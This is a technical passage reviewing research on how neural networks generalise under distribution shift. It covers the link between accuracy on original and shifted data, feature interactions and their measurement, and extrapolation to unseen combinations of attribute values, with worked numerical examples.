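In d dimensions, the overlap θ·Δ between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions. The last term therefore nearly vanishes, so accuracy after the shift depends almost entirely on accuracy before it. With α/γ = 0.7, accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% before the shift become 72%, 82% and 95% after it.

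The formula does not include training accuracy. If two networks both score 90% on new data, but one scored 100% in training and the other 91%, their generalisation gaps are 10 points and 1 point. On this line, both still score 82% after the shift. Overfitting therefore reduces accuracy after the shift only by lowering ordinary test accuracy. The steered networks of Deng and colleagues had very different gaps but similar test accuracies, so their accuracies should also be similar under a shift of this kind.

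By the same formula, an attacker who knows the models can choose a Δ whose overlap is large for some models and small for others, so the models no longer fall on a line. Miller and colleagues compare this to the known result that equally accurate models can differ widely in accuracy under attack, depending on how they were trained.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues found some shifts where accuracy on the original data did not closely predict accuracy on the shifted data. On Camelyon17, where a network has to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the R² between original and shifted accuracy was 0.44. When they matched the noise's pixel correlations to those of the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.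 Pretraining could also change the relation. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 classes without further training did better on the shifted images than their original accuracy would suggest.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested whether accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on the original data. They used more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks and 172 pairs of original and shifted image data sets. Some pairs showed this linear relationship. In others, networks with nearly the same original accuracy scored very differently on the shifted data, all the networks failed on it, or the two accuracies were hardly related. But higher original accuracy never went systematically with lower shifted accuracy, and they still recommend choosing the model that is most accurate on the original data.

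In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) did find such reversals in real data. They point out that a study that keeps only the models with the best original accuracy will miss the ones that do best after a shift. That criticism may apply to Wenzel and colleagues, who chose their training settings in a preliminary search that favoured the best performers.

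Pooling can hide reversals too. Salaudeen and colleagues searched each shifted test set for a large subset on which the more accurate models did worse. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, original and shifted accuracy correlated at 0.86 over all 71,433 images but at −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. The reversal covered about half of the test set for a collection of online comments, but only 6% for sketches of objects.

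Anyone who searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the result needs controls. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and checked them on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had almost none. The reversals therefore reflect something the models share, probably a reliance on unstable cues. They are not evidence of overfitting, because the original accuracies were measured on data the models had not seen in training.

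Label noise links overfitting to failure under shift more directly. Sanyal and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that noisy data and irrelevant features can together produce a large error after a shift. To memorise a mislabelled example, a model needs a detail that distinguishes it, usually one unrelated to the label. If that detail becomes more common after the shift, the model repeats the mistake on new inputs. High-order interactions could contribute to these errors, since Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on more wrong labels had stronger ones. This mechanism is probably the best reason to treat a large gap as a warning about shift, but it applies where the labels are noisy.

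A small gap between training and test accuracy is weak evidence that a network will work well on new kinds of data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image networks of five designs with many different settings. Some networks had almost the same training accuracy and test accuracy as each other, and so almost the same gap, but their internal features differed markedly in how well they worked on classes absent from training, such as those of CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Chou and colleagues tested the features by training a simple linear classifier on them.

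The internal features predicted this difference better than accuracy did. Each image is a point in a network's feature space, and the images of one class form a cloud. Networks whose clouds varied in fewer directions relevant to the classification transferred worse. Compact clouds make the original classes easier to separate, so a network can specialise in its own task at the expense of others. Chou and colleagues found the same relation in 20 published designs with two sets of ImageNet weights each. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older ones transferred better when their clouds were more varied. Learning new classes is a harder test than recognising familiar ones under a shift, so these results may not fully apply to that kind of shift. They also aren't direct evidence about interactions.

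### Attacks, corruption and natural shifts

Better models tend to do better on every test, so a plain correlation between two kinds of robustness may reflect only overall quality. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this in its tests of language models. It predicts each model's score on a shifted test from its ordinary accuracy, then subtracts that prediction from the actual score. If models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 60% on a shifted test, one that scores 64% has a difference of +4 points. The paper then checks whether models with positive differences on one shifted test also have them on another.

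Wenzel and colleagues also adjusted for ordinary test error. They measured error under two strengths of adversarial attack and 17 types of image corruption, then tested how well each predicted error on naturally shifted data. Ordinary test error was the best predictor available from a single data set. After accounting for it, they found that error under attack or corruption added little information, while accuracy on a different naturally shifted data set added a substantial amount.

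A factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few underlying quantities, supported the same conclusion. One factor accounted for most of the ordinary, corrupted and adversarial errors, and a separate one appeared only in the measurements on naturally shifted data. Corruption was more informative for networks that were trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real photographs than for networks trained on photographs and tested on artificial images. All these results concern image networks pretrained on ImageNet, but within that setting they are strong evidence against using attacks as a substitute for natural shifts.

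An older study, *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022), reached a compatible result by looking for models that beat the line. It related accuracy under shift to several properties of each network, including the size of its Jacobian, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Another property was how much fast variation the output shows as one image gradually turns into another of the same class. The table shows how much of the variation in CIFAR-10.1 accuracy each property explained among networks pruned in three ways, averaged over three designs.

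| Property | Ordinary pruning | Pruning with weights reset to early values | Pruning at initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Size of the Jacobian | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Fast variation between images of one class | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Sensitivity to tiny changes, the property closest to adversarial weakness, explained the least about performance under shift. Fast variation predicted that performance about as well as ordinary accuracy did, and networks with more fast variation performed worse. This gives some support to the idea that smoother functions perform better under shift, but networks with less fast variation also tend to have higher ordinary accuracy, so fast variation may add little information beyond accuracy.

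The pattern also changed with the type of shift. Under Gaussian noise, ordinary accuracy explained only 10% to 47% of the variation, and among networks pruned at initialisation, the more accurate ones tended to do worse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no single property was consistently the best explanation, and they stress that their results are correlations.

Some changes push the two kinds of robustness in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues' strongly smoothed CLIP model gained 2.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and lost almost 15 under attack. Adversarial training can also increase a model's reliance on misleading cues. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine when this happens, using a linear classifier with two features. The core feature always matches the label, and the misleading one matches it in most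 of the training data. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly each feature separates its two values, and let τ be the weight on the misleading feature relative to the core one. The accuracy is

Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

with a plus sign where the features agree and a minus sign where they conflict. Take m₁ = m₂ = 4. A classifier that ignores the misleading feature (τ = 0) is right 97.7% of the time in both groups. With τ = 0.5, it is right 99.6% of the time where the features agree and 81.4% where they conflict. If they agree in 95% of the training data, this raises accuracy there from 97.7% to 98.7%, but on data where they agree only half the time accuracy falls to 90.5%.

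Wang and colleagues then attacked the training data and trained a second classifier on it. An attack with a limit on its total (Euclidean) size changes each input in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. An attack with a limit on each input, like the one Deng and colleagues used, changes all inputs by the same amount. Earlier work had found that adversarial training usually makes a model depend more on the misleading feature. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in many cases, but attacks with the per-input limit reduced the dependence when the misleading correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, these attacks reduced the dependence only if the core feature was easy to separate. Standard adversarial training gave similar results in their experiments, which all used artificial data. So even in this simple setting, training against attacks can help or hurt under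 a correlation shift, depending on the data.

### What else the steered networks changed

The terms that Deng and colleagues added to steer their networks also changed how well the networks fitted the data and how confident their predictions were. On CIFAR-10, the small-context AlexNet ended with a training loss of 0.093, compared with 0.004 for the normal one.

A difference in confidence alone can produce this pattern. Suppose two networks choose between two classes, and both are right on all training examples and on 90% of new ones. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, and the other always gives it 0.90.

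| Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 0.460 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

The less confident network has a higher training loss, a lower test loss and a smaller gap between them, as the small-context networks do. Yet it would make the same decisions as the more confident one under any shift. This is a realistic concern because the term that suppresses an interaction works by penalising confident classifications.

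A control with matched fit could separate these explanations, either by stopping the normal network's training when its loss reaches 0.093 or by penalising confidence in its whole output until the two losses match. If the matched network had the same gap as the small-context one, context size would not be needed to explain the improvement. If the small-context network still did better, the case that its interactions explain the improvement would be much stronger. A check that takes even less compute is to divide a trained network's log-odds by a constant, which lowers its confidence without changing any decision.

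In Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, normal and large-context networks reached the same training loss (0.004 with AlexNet and 0.002 with VGG-16), but the large-context network had the larger gap both times. On Tiny-ImageNet, the large-context networks fitted the training data slightly less closely and still had larger gaps. Closer fitting therefore cannot explain why large-context networks generalise worse. Greater confidence on new images still might, because networks with near-zero training loss can differ greatly in how confident they are on images they haven't seen.

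Confidence is a poor explanation for the attack results, because rescaling the log-odds does not move the boundary between classes. An attack that succeeded before would still succeed. However, the attack results come only from small networks trained on two tabular data sets.

Both extra terms compare outputs on partly hidden copies of an example, so the steered networks were also trained on inputs that a normally trained network never receives. Hiding parts of images is itself a common form of data augmentation, so a fair control network should be trained on the same copies without any pressure on its interactions.

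The most useful experiment on distribution shift would follow Miller and colleagues by training many normal networks and many small-context ones to different levels of accuracy, then plotting shifted against original accuracy for both. If suppressing large contexts protects a network beyond what its original accuracy predicts, the small-context networks will lie above the line of the normal ones. If all of them lie on one line, the smaller gap brings no extra protection.

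### How the two meanings of order are connected

Interpreting the steered networks also requires knowing how context size relates to the number of inputs that act together. The link follows from the fact that the AND interactions add up to the output. Write I(T) for the interaction of the inputs in a set T. The output for any visible set S is then the sum of I(T) over all the subsets T of S. The interaction of a pair i and j in a context S is

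v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S),

where v(S, i) is the output with S and i visible. Now replace each output by its sum and count how often each set appears:

- A set with neither i nor j appears in all four sums, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.
- A set with i but not j appears in the first and second sums, and 1 − 1 = 0. The same goes for a set with j but not i, which appears in the first and third.
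- A set with both i and j appears only in the first sum, so it counts once.

The interaction of the pair in context S is therefore the sum of I over every set that consists of i, j and any subset of S, including the pair alone.

Deng and colleagues average this over all contexts of size m. A set with t members besides i and j counts only when all t of them are visible, which happens in a share

[m(m − 1) … (m − t + 1)] / [(n − 2)(n − 3) … (n − t − 1)]

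of contexts. For an image cut into 12 patches, the shares are:

| Interaction | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 9 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pair and one other patch (third order) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The pair and four other patches (sixth order) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1 |

Because of the first row, a purely pairwise model scores the same at every context size. Only a change in an interaction's value between context sizes is therefore evidence that the interaction depends on context. Normal networks have a U-shaped curve, so they must have some interactions above second order.

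By the same reasoning, the small-context networks must have them too. Three invented models with four inputs show why. The first sums the products of all pairs of inputs, the second outputs 1 if any input is visible, and the third outputs 1 only if all four are visible.

| Model | Pair interaction at m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | Highest order present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of pairwise products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
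| Any input is enough | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All inputs are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The "any input is enough" model looks simple when interactions are measured by context size, since its pair interactions vanish as soon as one other input is visible. But when the model is written in AND terms, it contains a fourth-order interaction, because higher-order terms have to cancel the pairwise ones. A network with strong interactions at small contexts and weak ones at large contexts must contain similar cancellations, so Deng and colleagues' "low-order" networks are not low-order in AND terms.

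This suggests another explanation for their robustness. Losing one input rarely changes the output in the "any input is enough" model, because the inputs are redundant, but losing any input changes it in the "all inputs are needed" model. If the steering moved networks between these extremes, the small-context ones may have resisted attack because they had backup evidence, just as a majority vote of three noisy copies is more reliable than one copy. Their ability to recognise objects from scattered local details fits this explanation. The experiments do not test it, but if it is right, redundancy protects a network whatever the order of its interactions.

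### What replaces a hidden input

All these measurements depend on what the researcher puts in place of a hidden input. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and hiding them replaces them with b₁ and b₂. The interaction is then

x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

For the inputs 3 and 2, the interaction is 6 if the replacement values are both zero and 2 if they are both 1. If x₁ equals its replacement value, the interaction is zero. For example, a grey patch in a photograph seems to interact with nothing if grey is also the colour used to hide patches.

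The value that replaces hidden inputs can even change the order of the interactions. For example, if a model multiplies three inputs that all equal 2, its output is 8. When zeros replace hidden inputs, the output is zero unless all three inputs are visible, so the third-order interaction accounts for all 8. When ones replace them, the output is 1 with everything hidden, and each single input, each pair and the triple adds 1 more. The third-order interaction then accounts for only 1 of the 8. The same model on the same input therefore appears purely third-order with zeros and mostly lower-order with ones.

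Partly hidden inputs are not ordinary data, so a network's response to them is itself behaviour under a shift. The problem is worst for small contexts, because at context size 0 all but two patches of an image are hidden, while at the largest size the image is almost intact. Deng and colleagues consider small-context interactions the most dependable, but they measure them on the least natural images.

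The interactions add up exactly to the network's output on the whole input, whatever the replacement value. Because this holds for any outputs on partly hidden inputs, however strange, it cannot show that the division into orders is meaningful. A better reply to these concerns is that comparisons between networks use the same replacement value, so any distortion should affect all the networks alike. This works well for networks trained in the same way. It is weaker for the steered networks, which were trained on partly hidden inputs and could have changed their response to hidden patches more than their response to whole images.

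A researcher can also replace a hidden input with a value from another example. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. For example, the result could be a ten-year-old with a long criminal record. Training all the networks on partly hidden inputs would bring such inputs into the training distribution, but people don't ordinarily use networks trained this way. The most convincing check is to repeat a measurement with several replacements and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

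### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Models with the same accuracy may rely on different interactions, so even a perfect measurement of one model may not describe another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this variation in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*. A *Rashomon set* contains all the models of some type whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's loss. For each pair of features, the researchers measured how much the loss rises when random values replace both, then subtracted the rises from replacing each one separately.

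One test used a network trained on an artificial function with known interactions. Scores based on that network barely distinguished the feature pairs that interacted from those that did not (0.56, where 0.5 is chance). Other models within the tolerance had much stronger interactions for the correct pairs.

They also used records of 7,214 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. To find alternative models, they multiplied a trained network's inputs by different factors and kept the versions whose loss rose by no more than 0.05. Across these versions, the interaction score of age and race ranged from −0.0009 to 0.0021, so even its sign was uncertain. When they instead retrained the network from different random starting weights, the range was about 200 times narrower. Models with similar loss and different interactions therefore exist, but ordinary training may seldom produce them.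 All the scores for pairs involving age were also below 0.003 in size, which is small compared with the tolerance of 0.05, so none of these models depended much on those interactions.

Such a set could provide the matched comparison that the steered networks lack. Researchers could choose models from it with the same training loss and test accuracy but different interactions, then compare them on naturally shifted data. Chou and colleagues showed that equally accurate networks can differ greatly on new data, but they did not measure the networks' interactions. Li and colleagues measured interactions in equally accurate models without testing accuracy under shift.

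## Predicting unseen combinations of familiar values

Two models can agree on every training example and still disagree about input combinations missing from the training data. Theory supports limiting interactions under this kind of coverage shift, because a model that allows fewer interactions needs fewer combinations in its training data to determine its predictions for the rest.

### Filling in a table

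The courier firm described earlier has no records of long trips in snow. Suppose its average delivery times, in hours, are as follows.

| | Summer | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 10 | 12 |
| Long trip | 15 | ? |

Snow adds 2 hours to a short trip. An additive model has to add the same 2 hours to a long trip, so it predicts 15 + 12 − 10 = 17. If the true time is 17 + c, the model's error is c. This equals the interaction between distance and snow that the model leaves out, because the second difference of the four true values is (17 + c) − 15 − 12 + 10 = c.

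A model with an interaction term can fit the three known cells perfectly and predict any number for the fourth. Every such number fits the data equally well, so the prediction depends on the learning method. Without the interaction term, the known cells allow only one prediction for the fourth, though it may be wrong.

That answer depends on the scale used for time. If snow multiplies delivery times by 1.2 instead of adding 2 hours, the missing value is 18 hours. A model that is additive in the logarithm of time predicts 18, and it fits the three known cells as well as the model that is additive in hours.

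### Counting cells

With more factors, the number of cells grows much faster than the number of parameters in an additive model. Five factors with four levels each form 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. An additive model needs one baseline value plus an effect for each factor's three other levels, or 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 parameters. Adding interactions for all ten pairs of factors, each with 3 × 3 = 9 parameters, brings the total to 106.

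| Highest order allowed | Parameters | Share of the 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 106 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 376 | 36.7% |
| 4 | 781 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100% |

Each observed cell supplies one equation, so a model needs at least as many cells as it has parameters. For the additive model, the baseline cell and the 15 cells that change a single factor are enough. The pairwise model also needs the 90 cells that change two factors. A model with interactions of every order needs every cell in the grid.

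Noise also affects the pairwise model's predictions more than the additive model's. Suppose each observed average has an independent error with standard deviation 1, and the task is to predict a cell in which all five factors differ from the baseline. The additive model, using its 16 cells, adds the five single-change values and subtracts four times the baseline, so the prediction's error has a standard deviation of √(5 + 16) ≈ 4.6. The pairwise model adds the ten two-change values, subtracts three times each single-change value and adds six times the baseline, which gives a standard deviation of √(10 + 45 + 36) ≈ 9.5.

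Leaving out real interactions can therefore improve predictions when the interactions are small. If all ten pairs have an interaction of 0.5, the additive model misses by 5 on average, and its total error, including noise, is about 6.8, compared with 9.5 for the pairwise model. If the interactions are 2 each, the additive model's total error is about 20.5. The two models have equal total error when each interaction is about 0.84. Measuring more cells reduces the noise and lowers that threshold.

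### Which cells have to be present

The data can cover more cells than the additive model has parameters and still not determine its predictions for unseen cells. Suppose the firm sorts its trips by four distances and four kinds of weather, but has sent vans on the two shorter distances only in the two milder kinds of weather, and on the two longer distances only in the two harsher ones. That gives eight cells, one more than the model's seven parameters. Adding 5 hours to the effect of each longer distance and subtracting 5 from the effect of each harsher kind of weather leaves the predictions for all eight cells unchanged, but raises the prediction for a long trip in mild weather by 5 hours. A single record of such a trip would remove this ambiguity.

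Dong and Ma (2023) develop this idea into a general theory in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. They prove that additive models extrapolate to new combinations if each feature keeps a similar distribution and the features' covariance is well conditioned, meaning that no feature is nearly a weighted sum of the others. In their example, a model that predicts lightning storms is trained on cities on the US west coast and used on the east coast. Both coasts have similar ranges of temperature and rainfall, but on the west coast the rain comes in the cold season.

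Let P be the training distribution and Q the later one. Dong and Ma consider every pair of additive models f and g and define

τ = the largest possible value of E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two distributions. If g is the true function, the mean squared error of f after the shift is at most τ times its error in training. For a table with two factors, they prove that

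τ ≤ (2/λ₂) · max Q(value)/P(value),

where the maximum runs over the individual values of each factor. To understand λ₂, draw a point for every row and every column, and join a row to a column if training includes their shared cell. λ₂ is zero if this graph falls into separate pieces, as in the example with eight cells, and positive if the graph is connected.

In the two-by-two table, λ₂ is 0.5 if the three known cells are equally common. If all later trips are long and snowy, each of these two values becomes three times as common as before, so the bound is (2/0.5) × 3 = 12. The exact worst case is 9, because errors of equal size in the three known cells can combine into an error three times as large in the fourth, and τ compares squared errors.

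The proof represents the difference between two additive models as a list of numbers, one for each row and each column. The average squared difference in training is a sum of products of these numbers, weighted by how often each cell occurs. The shift changes only the weights. The ratio of the average after the shift to the average in training can become very large only if some list makes the training average almost zero but not the average after the shift. A list with the same constant for every row and its negative for every column makes both averages zero, so it can't make the ratio large. λ₂ measures how close to zero any other list can bring the average.

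For numerical features, Dong and Ma assume that each feature has the same distribution before and after the shift and that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. Under these assumptions, τ is at most d/λ_min, where d is the number of features and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. For two features with correlation ρ, the bound is 2/(1 − |ρ|), which is 4 at a correlation of 0.5, 20 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.99.

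The bound depends only on correlations, even though the model can contain any curves. The proof splits each curve into a straight part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If two features have correlation ρ, their nth parts have correlation ρⁿ, which gets closer to zero as n grows. The straight parts are therefore the hardest to tell apart, and a linear model already has to separate those. Normal distributions give every combination some probability unless a correlation is perfect, so this version of the theorem covers combinations that are very rare in training. The version for tables also covers combinations that are missing altogether.

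A further theorem allows interactions. It divides the features into two groups and applies to models of the form f₁(group 1) + f₂(group 2), where each function can combine the features in its own group in any way. If all features are jointly normal and standardised so that those within a group are uncorrelated, the bound is 2/λ_min. But the theorem requires the joint distribution within each group to stay the same, not just the distribution of each feature. The proof does not extend to three or more groups.

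Dong and Ma tested this case in a simulation whose true function had the same two-part form. From the training distribution to the shifted one, loss rose from 0.00100 to 0.00118 for a network with that structure and from 0.00105 to 0.01235 for an unrestricted network. They also prove that two-layer ReLU networks in general have no such guarantee, by constructing one that outputs zero on all the training data and an arbitrarily large value at a point elsewhere. The proof does not show that training would find such a network.

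The simulation favours the structured network because the true function is additive, as the network assumes. If the true function is not additive, the guarantee is much weaker. Let ε be the mean squared error of the best additive model, averaged equally over training and later data. Any additive model's later error is then at most (8τ + 4)ε plus 4τ times its training error. At τ = 4, that is 36ε plus 16 times the training error. Training data alone cannot determine ε, because it also depends on the later data.

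### Missing combinations of attributes

The same arithmetic works for image classifiers. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, consider training data that lack whole combinations of attributes, such as a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land. For an image x with attributes z₁ to z_m, they assume that

p(x | z) is proportional to exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)).

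Each "energy" E measures how badly the image fits one attribute value, such as "waterbird" or "land background". It can depend on the whole image in any way, so the model can use complex interactions between pixels. The only requirement is that the attributes contribute separately. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks' outputs were close to a sum of a bird score and a background score.

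Under this assumption, the three groups in the training data determine the fourth:

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | waterbird, water) + log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + a constant.

This is the calculation 15 + 12 − 10 again. To generalise it, Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each value that is present. If the positions stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land, the missing group is

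(1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0).

The *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations contains every combination that is a weighted sum of them in this way, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model which fits the training combinations perfectly is also right for every combination in the hull, but can be wrong outside it. For two attributes, this condition matches Dong and Ma's, since the hull contains all the combinations within each connected piece of the table. If both attributes have d values, 2d − 1 well-chosen cells are enough for the hull to contain the whole table. For five attributes with four values each, the minimum is 16 combinations, which is also the number of parameters in the additive model.

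Training data rarely contain the best possible choice of combinations, so the paper also gives a bound for random ones. With m attributes of d values each, and d large,

2c(md + d log d)

random draws are enough to cover the grid with probability greater than 1 − 1/c. For ten attributes with a hundred values each, about 30,000 draws give a 90% chance of covering 10²⁰ combinations. The bound is much less useful for small grids. For the 1,024 cells above, it calls for more than 500 draws, although the proof puts the average number needed at no more than about 59.

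The constant in the formula for the missing group still affects how a classifier compares groups. Compositional risk minimisation (CRM) therefore first trains a classifier to predict all attributes together, with a separate offset for each combination in the training data. It then calculates new offsets for all combinations, including the missing ones, by averaging over training images, and treats all combinations as equally likely.

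Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the removed groups. NICO++, a dataset of objects in many settings, already lacked some combinations of object and setting.

| Data | Ordinary training | CRM with original offsets | CRM with new offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 55.7 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 58.9 | 81.8 |
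| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 30.4 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

The additive structure doesn't account for the whole gain over ordinary training, because CRM also uses labels for attributes such as the background. Among the other methods that use these labels, the best reached 67.8% on CelebA but 55.0% on MultiNLI and 65.7% on CivilComments, only a few points below CRM. These labels are unavailable in many practical settings.

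### Complex within concepts, simple between them

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) propose a more general rule in *Interaction Asymmetry*: "Parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of ...". For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, but the whole car can move along a street without changing the buildings. Different objects can still interact, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder, but in simpler ways.

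Brady and colleagues describe an image as a function f of hidden variables, with one group of variables for each concept. They limit the interactions between groups to an "order" n, but f can be as complex as necessary within a group. At n = 0, each pixel depends on only one concept. At n = 1, f is a sum of separate functions, one per concept. At n = 2, f can also include products of two variables from different concepts, such as ab, but not a²b. Their "order" therefore limits the degree of the terms that join concepts, not the number of inputs, by which ab and a²b would both be second-order.

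Suppose the true function and the model both obey the same limit everywhere, and the model has learned to represent each concept separately on the training data. Brady and colleagues prove for n up to 2 that the model is then also right about new combinations of the concept states in that data, and they conjecture the same for higher n.

The proof uses the fact that a short stretch of a polynomial determines the rest. Suppose f = a + b + cab, where a and b come from different concepts. For a fixed a, the rate at which f changes with a is 1 + cb, which is a straight line in b. Observing that line for small b is enough to predict it for large b. This method doesn't work for the courier's table, because its weather is either summer or snow, with nothing in between.

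The theorem assumes data without noise, which makes extrapolation look easier than it is. Suppose a and b each range from 0 to 1, but in every training example at least one of them is no greater than some small w. The second difference over the widest available rectangle is then cw. To predict f when both are 1, a model has to recover c by dividing that difference by w, so at w = 0.1 any error in measuring the difference becomes ten times as large. At w = 0, the training data contain no information about the interaction.

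Brady and colleagues tested whether image networks learn to separate objects, but did not test whether they handle new combinations. They trained the networks with one penalty on interactions between objects and another on using more internal variables than necessary. On CLEVR6, a collection of simple scenes with up to six objects, using both penalties raised a separation score from 54.8% to 83.8%. The score was 80.3% with the second penalty alone and 51.6% with the interaction penalty alone, so limiting interactions contributed only a small part of the gain.

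### Learning interactions from one input at a time

If only one input ever departs from its baseline, an interaction between two inputs seems impossible to learn. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that it can be possible if random noise enters the system in the right place. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a model can predict unseen combinations only by limiting its interactions. Their method, DExtrI, assumes that

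Y = Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·X + hₖ(ε)).

The first sum is additive. In the second, each term takes a weighted sum βₖ·X of the inputs, adds noise hₖ(ε), and then applies a curve gₖ. Most statistical models instead add the noise after the curve.

The case Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε follows a standard normal distribution, shows why this helps. When both inputs are 0, Y has a median of 1, and about 2.3% of its values are above 7.39, which corresponds to ε = 2. Setting either input alone to 1 raises the median to 2.72, the same effect as raising ε by 1. Setting both to 1 should therefore act like raising ε by 2, which gives a median of 7.39. Rare, large values of ε make this prediction possible because they show how the curve behaves beyond the range either input can reach alone. An additive model of the medians predicts only 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44.

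The argument works only if the interaction part of Y rises steadily with ε, so that each percentile of Y corresponds to one value of the noise. Šola and colleagues also assume, among other conditions, that the noise has no upper or lower limit, that the curves gₖ are smooth and not polynomials, and that every term in the second sum involves at least two inputs. They prove that, under these conditions, unlimited data with one active input at a time determine the full distribution of Y for every combination of values within the observed ranges.

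The last of these conditions does much of the work. Consider the rival formula

Y = exp(ε) · (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1).

The rival model gives the same distribution as exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε) whenever one input is 0, but when both inputs are 1, its median is 4.44 instead of 7.39. Data that vary only one input at a time, with the other held at 0, therefore cannot distinguish the two. DExtrI's assumptions exclude the rival because the rival contains terms such as exp(x₁ + ε), in which noise acts on a single input. If real noise acts that way, DExtrI can mistake a change in spread for an interaction.

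Šola and colleagues tested DExtrI on two large drug screens. They trained on cancer cells' responses to single drugs and predicted their responses to combinations. The table gives mean squared errors on a scale where the training responses have a variance of 1.

| Screen | Single-drug measurements | Combination measurements | DExtrI | Additive network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
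| O'Neil | 11,856 | 358,560 | 1.045 | 1.675 | 2.519 |
| ALMANAC | 1,363,939 | 2,045,907 | 0.820 | 0.731 | 0.807 |

DExtrI's error was 38% lower than the additive network's on O'Neil but 12% higher on ALMANAC. Even in the better results, the typical error was close to one standard deviation of the training responses. A model can therefore sometimes learn useful interactions from single drugs, but these results don't justify using DExtrI by default.

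It did better at predicting how training settings affect a neural network's error rate. It predicted the effects of changing several settings together, using 39 runs that varied one of five settings at a time, and was more accurate than the additive network on seven of eight tasks. The margin was sometimes small (3.48 against 3.58 on "australian") and sometimes large (1.66 against 2.26 on "credit_g"). The software does not enforce all the theorem's conditions, so its successes support the theory only indirectly.

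On six other data sets, Šola and colleagues trained on records in which at most one measurement was far from its typical value. DExtrI had the lowest average error on all six. On data from a gas turbine, with 10% of the records used for training, its error was 1.28, compared with 7.48 for an ordinary network and 47.0 for the additive one. Measurements on a turbine tend to change together, so records in which only one is far from its typical value probably cover a narrow range. The test data may therefore have contained new values as well as new combinations, which would remove the additive model's main advantage.

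### Values outside the training range

Additivity alone does not guarantee accurate predictions for new values. If the courier firm has never sent a van out on icy roads, an additive model has no data to set its parameter for ice. The ratio of later to earlier frequency in Dong and Ma's bound is then infinite, because ice has zero frequency in training. Mahajan and colleagues likewise assume that every attribute value appears somewhere in training.

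For a numerical input, the prediction outside the training range depends on how the model extends the function it learned. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent becomes linear almost immediately outside the training range along any straight path away from the origin. The output becomes linear because, far enough along such a path, every ReLU unit stays either on or off.

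Suppose an additive model uses such a network for the term x², with training values between −1 and 1. If the network continues in a straight line from x = 1 with the curve's slope at that point, 2, it predicts 5 at x = 3 instead of 9, even though the model contains no interactions. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that networks of this kind extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data are diverse enough.

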